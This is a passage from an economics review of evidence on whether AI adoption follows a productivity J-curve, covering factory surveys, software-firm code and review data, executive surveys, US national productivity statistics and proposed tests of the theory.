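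The multiplier of 10 is hard to believe for AI. It implies that hidden work makes up about 8% of national output, equivalent to one worker in twelve spending the whole year preparing for AI. Yet the executives in the four-country survey that Gao describes used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. A multiplier of 2 or 3 requires much less hidden work, but would still mean that official figures miss a quarter to half a percentage point of growth. That is substantial compared with official TFP growth, which averaged 0.4% a year from 2005 to 2017.

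Even a multiplier of 2 or 3 may be too high for much of the money. When a cloud company builds a data centre, the building and the chips are ordinary assets, and investors have historically valued a dollar of ordinary assets at about a dollar. The cloud company's customers do the retraining and reorganisation. The effort this takes has no fixed relation to the price of the data centre, so multiplying that price by a number from a study of computer users is close to guesswork.

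Estimating a new multiplier from AI companies' share prices would not help much. Those prices are high largely because investors expect AI to become very productive. A forecaster who treats the high prices as evidence of hidden investment, and then uses that investment to explain why productivity is still low, is using investors' expectations to support the forecaster's own prediction.

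## What happens inside firms that adopt AI

Share prices and invoices may suggest that a firm has hidden assets, but they show little about what its staff are doing. Other studies have looked inside firms that adopt AI and found the clearest fall in productivity in American factories before generative AI. More recent records from software firms help explain why faster coding has led to so little extra software.

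### American factories before generative AI

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve inside individual businesses, using US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers' AI use in 2017 and 2021. In the 2021 survey, managers at about 28,500 plants reported whether they used AI for six kinds of work, such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and whether they used particular technologies, such as machine vision. About 23% of American plants used any AI. The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use. They also linked the 2017 survey to other government records to follow about 55,000 firms over time.

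McElheran and colleagues found that plants using more AI in 2021 were slightly less productive after accounting for size, industry, machinery and buildings. Total factor productivity (TFP) was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation of AI use, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Before these adjustments, a plant with one standard deviation more AI produced about 10% more, but mainly because bigger plants used more AI. This advantage disappeared among plants of similar size in the same industry, even though plants with more AI had more machinery and buildings and so should have produced more.

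In a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict its use of AI. This makes it less likely that AI looks harmful only because struggling plants adopted it. The researchers also compared firms with their own past, assuming that practically none of them used AI in 2012. By 2017, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with a fall in productivity of about 2%.

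### Where the 44% figure comes from

McElheran and colleagues also estimated a far larger TFP loss, roughly 44% for each standard deviation of AI use, using an instrumental variable. Such a variable affects how much AI a plant uses but, ideally, has no other connection to its productivity.

The survey asked managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, and 12% named a lack of AI expertise. Plants whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI, by about 0.08 standard deviations, but produced about 6% less per worker than otherwise similar plants. If the small difference in AI use caused the whole 6% gap, an increase of a full standard deviation, about 12 times as large, would cause a much larger loss. The same calculation for TFP gives a loss of 44%, with a margin of error from about 13% to 65%.

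This estimate applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on whether they already had the expertise. Plants that were keen to use AI would have hired experts or managed without them, and plants with no use for AI would not have adopted it even with the expertise. Only about 3% of the sample falls between these two groups. These marginal adopters tended to belong to larger companies, but they were much less likely than the average plant to be highly digitised, and they were usually not at headquarters. They may have been installing AI with poor data and little help. A separate estimate showed no clear loss for plants where managers said AI was widely used.

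Even for the marginal plants, the size of the loss is doubtful. Managers who complain about a lack of AI expertise have presumably looked into AI, and managers who look into new technology may run better plants. In that case, some of the 6% gap would exist without AI. McElheran and colleagues checked two groups in which expertise made no difference to AI use: workshops that make small custom batches, and companies with a single plant. They found no clear productivity gap in either, as they had hoped, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of 6%. The evidence that AI lowered productivity is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a 44% loss.

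### What the factories lost

McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement". Their instrumental-variable estimates suggest that AI also led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. Half-finished goods pile up when one stage of production falls behind the stage before it. Uncounted training would also lower measured productivity, but it would not explain the increase in half-finished goods. Some of the loss may still be hidden investment, because nobody recorded how much time staff spent learning the new systems.

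AI use also reduced structured management in plants at least 25 years old. Such management includes simple routines that many factories rely on, such as a whiteboard where workers write down problems as they notice them. Non-managers in these plants became less likely to review performance figures or know the production targets.

McElheran and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation of AI lowered these older plants' TFP by 68%, and that losing the management practices could by itself have lowered it by 32%. They conclude that the abandoned practices explain roughly half of the loss. But percentage losses compound, so a plant that has lost 32% must lose a further 53% of what remains to reach a total loss of 68%. Calculated this way, the abandoned practices explain about a third of the loss. The April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* also gives this share.

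Young firms did better, perhaps because they had fewer established routines to disrupt. In the equation McElheran and colleagues fitted for 2012 to 2017, AI was associated with higher productivity at firms younger than about 13 years and lower productivity at older ones. Firms that focused on reaching new markets also had smaller losses.

The factory evidence fits adjustment costs well, but in some plants the AI may have been unsuitable. If a factory replaced its inspectors with a camera system that missed defects, output would fall and unfinished goods would pile up, just as they would if the system were excellent but nobody had learned to use it yet. The survey had no question about how well the AI worked. The estimated loss was smaller in plants that make large volumes of a few products, where AI has many similar examples to learn from. This suggests that the technology's suitability for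 the work mattered as well as the disruption.

### Did the factories recover?

Firms that used more AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster in between. AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 0.8% more growth in employment over the four years, 0.5% more in sales and 0.3% more in sales per worker. The gain in sales per worker was about 2% for a one-year-old firm and 1% for a five-year-old one, and fell to zero by about age 45.

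McElheran and colleagues interpret these results as the rising part of a J-curve, but the rise is small. The average surviving firm gained 0.3% in sales per worker, whereas AI had been associated with a fall in productivity of about 2% in the earlier period. If these slightly different measures are roughly comparable, the typical survivor had made up less than a fifth of its loss by 2021. The later figures also conflict, because sales per worker should have fallen if employment grew by an extra 0.8% and sales by only 0.5%. The conflict probably arises because the researchers adjusted each figure for a different starting value, but it is still a reason not to rely on the exact sizes.

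The calculation also leaves out firms that closed, which is a more basic problem. If adopting AI caused the weakest firms to close, the survivors would look better on average even if none of them had improved. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their later results are less reliable than their estimates of the initial loss and are probably too favourable. They also did not know what year each firm adopted AI, so they could not say how long recovery takes.

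All of this happened before ChatGPT. The AI in these factories inspected products, predicted breakdowns and guided vehicles, and using it could mean rearranging a production line. An office worker can try a chatbot one afternoon and stop using it the next day, so there is little reason to expect generative AI to cause losses as large, although an office can also abandon a working routine before its replacement is ready.

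### Software firms write more code

Programmers adopted generative AI early, and their tools record much of what they do. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records come from Jellyfish, a company that helps managers monitor their engineering teams, and cover the code engineers wrote, the tasks they completed and the meetings in their calendars.

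The firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and small trials took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had just adopted AI with changes over the same months at firms that had not. For coding assistants, they counted a firm as an adopter from its first business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. Their results therefore average over every engineer at the firm, including those who never opened the tool.

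They studied AI assistants, which suggest code while an engineer works, and AI agents, which carry out longer tasks with less supervision. A commit is a saved change to the code, and a pull request is a larger set of changes that an engineer submits for colleagues to check.

| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not statistically significant | +30% |
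| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not statistically significant | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small and not statistically significant | Small and not statistically significant; above +12% ruled out |

Engineers wrote 30% more code with agents, but their firms completed at most 12% more work, and possibly no more than before. Bigger tasks could have hidden an increase in output, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change. The firms didn't noticeably shrink either. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment after adoption, though they are less precise for engineers alone.

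Much of the gain was lost at code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and colleagues sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Developers who used all the types of AI tool studied produced about 17 times as many lines of code as they would have otherwise, but only 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions of a program). Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but their total use did not rise.

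These gains are much larger than those at the Jellyfish firms. One reason is that Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who had started to use AI, rather than everyone at a firm with a licence. They also relied mainly on public projects, where a developer may not need anyone's permission to add code. Even there, most of the extra code did not lead to extra releases.

### How one slow stage limits the whole

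Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of software production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. At an elasticity of zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work, while at a high elasticity, plenty of code could make up for a lack of human work.

A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Let $C$ be the amount of code and $H$ the human work of checking and releasing it, with both equal to 1 before AI arrives. Finished output is:

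$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If AI increases code by 30% and human work stays the same, finished output rises by only 11%. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code by 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the result is close to the Jellyfish firms' results, where 30% more code brought at most 12% more completed work.

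This problem differs from the one in the factories, because neither study of software found that firms completed less work after they adopted AI. The typical firm saw little change, and that could continue for years without any later rise. The model does not predict when the human work will speed up.

### One company's order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company would measure progress by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month, and it paid for AI tools without a spending limit.

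The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that engineers did not reach the target just by splitting their changes into smaller ones. Developers were not just working longer hours either. Spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer each month.

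He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase AI caused by comparing the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first and was higher still among developers who had used AI a lot. Their main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from an increase that all developers shared. AI may have caused some of that too, for example through better models or automated code review.

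A small gain that grows with use resembles the later part of a J-curve, but the average gain did not grow steadily with time. It was 32% three months after developers started using AI, 27% after six months and 41% after nine. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Engineers with more to do may use AI more, so some of this difference could exist even if practice made nobody better.

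Second, the gain was about 44% in codebases created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An old codebase may contain years of undocumented decisions that neither an AI nor a new colleague would know about, so the smaller gain could reflect either the company's disorganised records or a limit of the AI.

Third, AI companies released several better models during these months. He and colleagues checked whether AI users pulled further ahead of other developers after each release, and found no clear sign of it. But after the last release, only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a reliable comparison. The same difficulty will affect most studies of this kind, because the longer researchers wait for a delayed gain, the more the AI will have improved and the fewer non-users will be left.

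The company was also an unusually favourable case. A pull request is only an intermediate product, and he and his colleagues had no records of completed tasks like those from the Jellyfish firms, so the company could have doubled its pull requests without finishing twice as much software.

### Is code review a missing complement or a defect in the AI?

The company's reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% before the order to 68% by the end, when automated reviewers checked 84%. Because the total had tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Human reviews also became more superficial. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while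 the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and can review up to 110. With AI it writes 130, so it releases 110 and the rest wait. An outsider sees 30% more code written but only 10% more released. One explanation is that the AI is good enough, but the firm hasn't yet made the complementary investments that the J-curve describes, such as training more reviewers and writing better automated tests. Another is that the AI isn't reliable enough. If it made so few mistakes that 20 of its changes needed no human review, the team could release all 130 without those investments. The outsider's figures are consistent with both explanations.

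*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) defends the first reading and places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of a J-curve. It argues that the bottleneck is in firms' practices, because they have adopted the tools but still lack disciplined ways to specify what the code should do and verify the result. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure whether firms with better practices avoid the bottleneck.

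Engineers reviewed each other's code long before they had AI, so the need for review alone is not evidence that the AI is bad. Comparing how much checking AI and human changes need is more informative. At the Jellyfish firms, reviewers sent back a larger share of changes after the firms began using agents, which suggests that quality was part of the problem. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company labelled as written by AI spent about 20% longer in human review and received about 9% more comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. At that company, the tripling of volume was probably a much bigger burden than any extra difficulty in each change.

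The company dealt with this by letting people check less. The share of changes that engineers later had to reverse did not rise, and neither did quick bug fixes after AI-written changes. If this continues, some of the old reviewing was unnecessary or AI could do it, and the company removed its bottleneck largely by changing its rules. But these measures count only problems that somebody notices soon, and a security hole or code that nobody understands could take years to become expensive.

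Both readings are probably partly right. A firm needs careful reviewers because it can't predict which of the AI's changes are wrong, and it would need fewer reviewers if the AI were more reliable. The automated reviewers also fit both readings, since the company had to reorganise around them but could do so only because AI had become, or at least seemed, good enough to review code. Demirer and colleagues similarly expect the bottleneck to depend both on how much models improve and on how widely firms use them at later stages of production.

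### Executives see gains that revenue does not show

Few industries keep records as detailed as software firms do, so economists often survey managers instead. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 senior financial executives in the United States between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and the number of employees. Subtracting the change in employees from the change in revenue gives a second estimate of the productivity gain.

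| Average gain from AI | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives reported it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Output per worker, implied by revenue and jobs | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues call the lower figure "measured productivity", but it also comes from the executives' own judgements about what AI did, rather than from company accounts. The comparison therefore shows that executives gave inconsistent answers, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

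Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason is delay. An analyst who writes reports faster in 2025 may not bring in new clients until 2026. As evidence, they note that the gain executives reported for 2025 equals the gain implied by their revenue forecasts for 2026, which is consistent with revenue following a year later. One of them, John Graham, told Fortune (2026) that the executives might just be "optimistic" but that timing was the more important reason.

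The match between the two 1.8% figures is weak evidence, because the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people. An executive who overestimates what AI has done will probably overestimate what it will do next. These executives have a good record of forecasting their firms' total sales, but that doesn't mean they can tell how much of those sales AI caused. Similarly, the executives in the four-country survey that Gao described had mostly seen no effect so far, but *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

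Some evidence suggests that managers can misjudge how much AI helps. He et al. cite early studies in which programmers liked their AI tools even though researchers measured little or no benefit. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity.

The gap could also arise without delay or error. If every accounting firm works faster and competition forces them all to cut their fees, each produces more without earning more. The survey's broad answer categories could have contributed too. Suppose an executive thinks AI raised revenue by 0.9% and reduced staff by 0.9%. The nearest answer to both questions is "little to no change", which counts as zero. But the executive would put the resulting productivity gain of 1.8% in the 1% to 5% category, which counts as about 3%.

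Delay is a reasonable explanation, but little in the survey favours it over optimism. The obvious test is to ask the same executives in early 2027 what AI did for their revenue and jobs in 2026. If their answers imply a gain well below 1.8%, the gain they expected did not arrive after a one-year delay. A result near 1.8% would give the delay explanation some support, and more if the figure came from company accounts and revenue rose more at the firms that had reported large gains the year before.

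### After the first years

Most firms are still at an early stage with generative AI. Baslandze and colleagues call its adoption "widespread but shallow" in a later summary of their survey. Executives told Peck in November 2026 that most companies had given workers access to AI tools but hadn't worked out what to do next (*AI's anti-change agents*, 2026).

AI use is growing quickly at some firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics paid by the company, examines organisations that buy ChatGPT for their workers. Those that had adopted it by June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with it by March 2026. Among American public companies, adopters spent more than non-adopters on research and on sales and administration, the usual signs of intangible investment. These firms may be better prepared to benefit from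 AI, but they may also have been more successful to begin with.

Danish records avoid part of this problem. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) identified Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 and followed their payrolls month by month. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below its earlier trend than employment at non-adopters had. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than dismissing existing staff.

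The Danish firms thus reduced their workforces, whereas the American manufacturers that survived to 2021 had added workers. But payrolls alone can't show whether the Danish firms became more productive. A firm that produces as much as before with 11% fewer people has made a large gain, but a firm may also hire less because it is losing customers.

A dip in productivity after a firm adopts AI is direct evidence of a loss, but it doesn't show that gains will follow. A convincing test of a later upswing would track every adopter from the start, including those that closed or gave up on AI, and record their sales as well as their payrolls. The American factory study comes closest to this so far, and it found a modest recovery among the firms that survived.

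## National productivity statistics since generative AI

Firms report modest gains from AI on average, but some economists think these gains already show up in national statistics. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve model, estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with 1.4% a year over the previous decade. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Brynjolfsson saw the economy moving from an investment phase to a harvest phase, in which firms' earlier efforts start to raise measured output.

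The estimate came after the government cut its figure for jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. GDP seemed to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. If output was rising that fast with so few extra workers, each worker had to be producing more. Brynjolfsson cautioned that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend.

### The official figures

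Official figures for the whole of 2025 came out three weeks later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth in output per hour at 2.2%, then raised it to 2.3% in the November edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Both figures compare the average for 2025 with the average for 2024. Comparing the fourth quarters of the two years gave 2.8% at first, close to Brynjolfsson's estimate, but the bureau has since lowered that figure to 2.4%. The fourth quarter turned out much weaker than it had looked in February. Businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of GDP, increased their output at an annual rate of only 1.0%.

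The 1.4% baseline is a bigger problem for the claim. On the bureau's index, output per hour rose by 15.8% between 2017 and 2024, or about 2.1% a year, so growth in 2025 was only slightly faster than in the previous seven years. The 1.4% baseline is closer to the 1.5% a year that the bureau reports for the 2007 to 2019 business cycle. Recent productivity growth was fastest in 2024, at 3.2%, although fewer firms were using AI then than in 2025.

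The table gives the bureau's quarterly figures, with the latest quarter as Reuters reported it after a December revision.

| Quarter | Growth from the previous quarter, annualised | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | −0.1% | 2.3% |
| 2025 Q2 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 2025 Q3 | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| 2025 Q4 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 2026 Q1 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 2026 Q2 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 2026 Q3 | 4.9% | 2.4% |

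Productivity growth has held up since Brynjolfsson made the claim, but it hasn't accelerated. Year-over-year growth has stayed between 2.3% and 2.8%, whereas it was above 3% for most of 2024. A rate of 4.9% would be extraordinary if it lasted, but growth was almost that high for two quarters in mid-2025 and then fell to 1.2%.

### How much of the growth came from AI?

Brynjolfsson persuaded at least one prominent sceptic, the economist Jason Furman. According to Imas, Furman had doubted that AI was affecting national figures but changed his position in March 2026. Furman pointed out that output per hour was 2.2% higher than the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, just before the pandemic. Its growth since the end of 2019 was also the second fastest of any business cycle since 1973, though only average for the period since the Second World War. Both comparisons include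 almost three years before ChatGPT existed.

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve accept that productivity growth has risen but attribute most of the rise to causes that predate generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, too early to include the strong third quarter. They also expect AI to have large and lasting effects, and think growth may rise further over the next several years as firms learn to use it. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, found their conclusion unsurprising and also expects AI to matter later. Brynjolfsson and the Fed economists therefore disagree much more about whether the gains have started than about whether they will come.

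Estimates of AI's contribution vary widely, but none that Imas collects explains most of the productivity growth in 2025. The Penn Wharton Budget Model put AI's contribution to TFP growth that year at about 0.01 percentage points. The St. Louis Fed made a rough calculation that AI had raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, or around 0.4 points a year. It relied on workers' own estimates of the time they had saved, which can be far too high. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed American executives, whose answers about revenue and jobs implied a gain of 0.6% in 2025. If that figure held for the whole economy, other factors would still account for about 1.7 points of the 2.3% growth.

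### Why economists read the same figures differently

Estimates of recent productivity growth depend heavily on the starting date. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and calculates growth of 2.7% a year from then until late 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures from the end of 2019, the last peak before the pandemic, and gets 2.2% a year. Batten's figure is higher largely because productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022, so measuring from 2023 includes the rebound but not the fall.

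Batten's date also makes it hard to credit AI with starting the acceleration. ChatGPT was only weeks old then, so firms could hardly have reorganised around it. Even at the end of 2025, only about 18% of American firms had adopted AI, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026). But AI could have sustained a recovery that something else began, and the national totals can't rule that out.

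If adopters produced 18% of national output, their productivity would have had to rise by about 5.6% in a single year to add one percentage point to national growth. The necessary gain would be smaller if adopters were mostly large firms, but larger if many of them hardly used AI. Brynjolfsson replies that a small group of "power users" is automating whole sequences of work with AI agents and finishing in hours what used to take weeks. Such users may well exist, but they would have to produce a large share of national output to raise the national average noticeably.

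#### Busy workers and new equipment

Output per hour also rises when businesses are busier. If a hotel's staff look after 80 guests one week and 100 the next without working longer hours, their measured productivity rises by 25%, even if the hotel is run in the same way. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, uses a San Francisco Fed measure designed to remove this effect. On that measure, productivity grew by only 0.2% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, which Frey contrasts with a headline rate of 1.8%.

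The comparison has two problems. First, the 1.8% was an annualised rate for one quarter, which the bureau has since cut to 1.2%. The official figure that matches Frey's period is growth over the whole year, now 2.4%, so the gap is wider than Frey suggests. Second, Frey describes the 0.2% as labour productivity but cites the San Francisco Fed's page on total factor productivity (TFP). If the 0.2% is TFP growth, it leaves out the benefit of giving workers more equipment, so it would be lower than growth in output per hour.

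That benefit could be large during a building boom. Rearranging the standard growth-accounting equation separates it from TFP:

$$g_Y - g_L = g_A + s_K\,(g_K - g_L)$$

The left side is growth in output per hour. On the right are TFP growth and the contribution from capital growing faster than hours of work. Workers received 53% of business income in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47% for capital. If data-centre construction made the nation's capital grow one percentage point faster, output per hour would therefore grow almost half a point faster with no change in TFP. (Imported chips add nothing to domestic output when a company buys them, because GDP subtracts imports, but they count as capital once they are running.)

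Brynjolfsson's 2.7% was an estimate of labour productivity growth, whereas the later part of the J-curve, the harvest phase, is a rise in measured TFP. If Frey's 0.2% is TFP growth, it is more direct evidence against a harvest phase than against a pickup in output per hour, but one year's figure is weak evidence. Economists cannot observe effort, so they infer it from signs such as changes in the length of the working week, and any error in that inference directly affects the TFP estimate.

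#### Revised jobs and revised output

The employment revision behind Brynjolfsson's claim had only a small effect on productivity. In March 2026 the bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised productivity growth for 2024 by 0.2 percentage points. Flat employment is also poor evidence that AI was replacing people. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that the labour force had barely grown over the previous year either, so employers had few additional people to hire.

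Later revisions to output were larger. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics put annualised growth at 0.8% for the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4% for the second, and in November it raised those figures to 1.4% and 2.1%. In November it also raised its estimate of 2025 productivity growth for nonfarm businesses as a whole, but cut the estimate for corporations outside finance from 2.9% to 2.1%. An AI contribution of half a percentage point would be smaller than several of these changes, so nobody could reliably detect it in one year's national total.

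### Industries that make AI and industries that use it

Industry figures offer stronger evidence that AI is raising productivity. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that since generative AI appeared, productivity in that sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. Ma also quotes Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who noted that information and communication technology firms were producing more with fewer staff in the third quarter of 2025. Brown thought the early job cuts were probably a correction for overhiring during the pandemic, but he took the fact that they continued while the industry boomed as a sign that AI was having an effect.

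By contrast, manufacturing productivity rose 0.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and has grown about 0.5% a year since the end of 2019.

The information sector includes companies that sell AI as well as companies that use it. Carollo and colleagues find that AI model makers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. A model maker that doubles its sales with few extra staff raises the sector's productivity even if its customers gain nothing. The J-curve predicts gains for the customers, so Robert Gordon's objection about computers applies here too.

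The executives' survey suggests that some customers are making small gains. Imas puts the implied gain in 2025 at about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. This is roughly the ranking one would expect if AI were responsible, since AI has more uses in office work.

### Weak growth and strong growth both fit

The review that Imas updates as new studies appear shows how easily the J-curve can fit new data. It suggests that weak national figures may reflect the descending part of the curve. Its March 2026 update says the newest figures show signs of AI productivity gains, and the review also reports Brynjolfsson's view that the harvest phase has begun. Each statement is reasonable, but the J-curve can explain both weak and strong growth, so neither gives it much support.

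Under the working formula for the J-curve, the same measured productivity figure can correspond to very different rates of true growth, depending on how fast hidden investment is growing.

Suppose measured TFP growth rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, hidden investment is 3% of total output, and ordinary capital grows by 3% a year. At first, hidden investment is growing by 37% a year, so true TFP growth is about 1.5%. There are at least two ways to explain the rise:

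| What happens to hidden investment | True TFP growth before | True TFP growth after |
|---|---|---|
| Its growth slows from 37% to 4.5% a year | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| It keeps growing by 37% a year | 1.5% | 2.5% |

An apparent productivity boom may only mean that hidden investment has slowed and growth is no longer being understated. But if hidden investment has not slowed, the economy really has sped up and official figures still understate its growth. The official productivity figures are the same in both cases, so forecasters cannot use them to tell which has happened.

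A harvest phase normally requires the growth of hidden investment to slow, and there is little sign of this with AI. Carollo and colleagues report that adoption is growing rapidly and that data-centre investment will probably increase further. Most firms have yet to use AI intensively, so most of the training and redesign presumably lies ahead. Strong productivity growth in these conditions would more likely mean that AI's gains already exceed the cost of preparing for it, or that the growth has other causes. Firms could also be harvesting older investments in software and cloud computing, which would be a J-curve that began before generative AI.

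### A test that the J-curve could fail

To test the theory, researchers would have to measure intangible investment without using productivity figures or share prices. They could ask firms how many hours staff spent on AI training and redesigning their work, and add what the firms paid consultants. They could then compare industries that do similar work and had similar productivity growth before AI.

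| Spending on AI training and redesign | Measured TFP growth the J-curve predicts, compared with similar industries |
|---|---|
| Rising fast | Lower |
| Rose fast, then levelled off | Higher for some years |
| Never rose much | About the same as before |

The clearest evidence against the J-curve would be industries that spent heavily on reorganisation, stopped increasing that spending, and several years later were still growing no faster than the rest. That would suggest the spending had no lasting benefit. The J-curve's initial dip would also be a poor explanation for weak national growth if productivity were just as weak in industries that had spent almost nothing on AI. Likewise, if growth picked up equally in industries that hardly use AI, earlier investment in AI would probably not be the cause.

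Some of this work has begun. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* combines surveys of workers and employers to measure AI use by state and industry in 2025 and early 2026, then tests whether industries in states where they used AI more had grown faster between 2016 and 2024. It compares the same industry across states, so a nationwide trend such as a software boom would not distort the result. But the growth came before the measured AI use, so a positive link could mean that thriving businesses are keener to adopt AI. A J-curve test would also need figures on training and redesign for each state and industry.

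Imas describes a study by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues of more than 12,000 European firms, surveyed between 2019 and 2024. It estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, and that each additional percentage point of spending on training added 5.9 percentage points to the gain. This supports the idea that AI works better alongside other investments. It does not show a J-curve, in which measured productivity would fall during a training drive before rising.

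Countries could provide a similar comparison, since firms in most rich countries can buy much the same AI. Under the J-curve, a country whose firms increased their spending on reorganisation early should fall behind at first and pull ahead later. If such countries never pulled ahead, that would count against the J-curve. The five-country estimates of hidden investment stop in 2020, too early to test this, and adoption figures are not comparable across countries. Aldasoro and colleagues report that 36% of firms in countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands use AI, twice the Census Bureau's figure for the United States, but the gap probably reflects differences between the surveys more than differences between the firms.

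Before seeing the results, researchers would also have to choose which industries and spending measures to examine and how long to wait for gains. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre that tracks AI's effects on jobs, recommends specifying in advance where the effects should appear. Without a deadline, supporters of the J-curve explanation can always respond to another weak year by saying that the productivity gains are still to come.

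## Delay or missing capability: the dispute and the cases that test it

National figures cannot yet show whether AI's benefits are merely delayed or whether AI lacks abilities that work requires. Forecasters who want an answer sooner have argued about how fast a truly capable AI would spread. They can also look at settings where using AI requires little reorganisation, since delay cannot easily explain failures there.

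### Would a capable AI spread slowly?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for models that can't do most valuable work. Companies hire people all the time, and Patel thinks an AI with a human employee's abilities would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but a firm happy with one copy of an AI could start another. Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argues that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away and that human-level AI could do whatever they do.

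Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. A biologist told an AI researcher that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and that the biologist's other small tasks change from day to day. People learn such tasks from experience and a few words of correction, so nobody has to build a training programme for each one. AI companies were also paying for exercises to train their models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which they would hardly need if the models could soon learn for themselves.

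Patel also cited AI companies' revenue as evidence. He argued that because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, firms should be willing to spend trillions on an AI that could replace them. AI companies' revenue was about 10,000 times too low.

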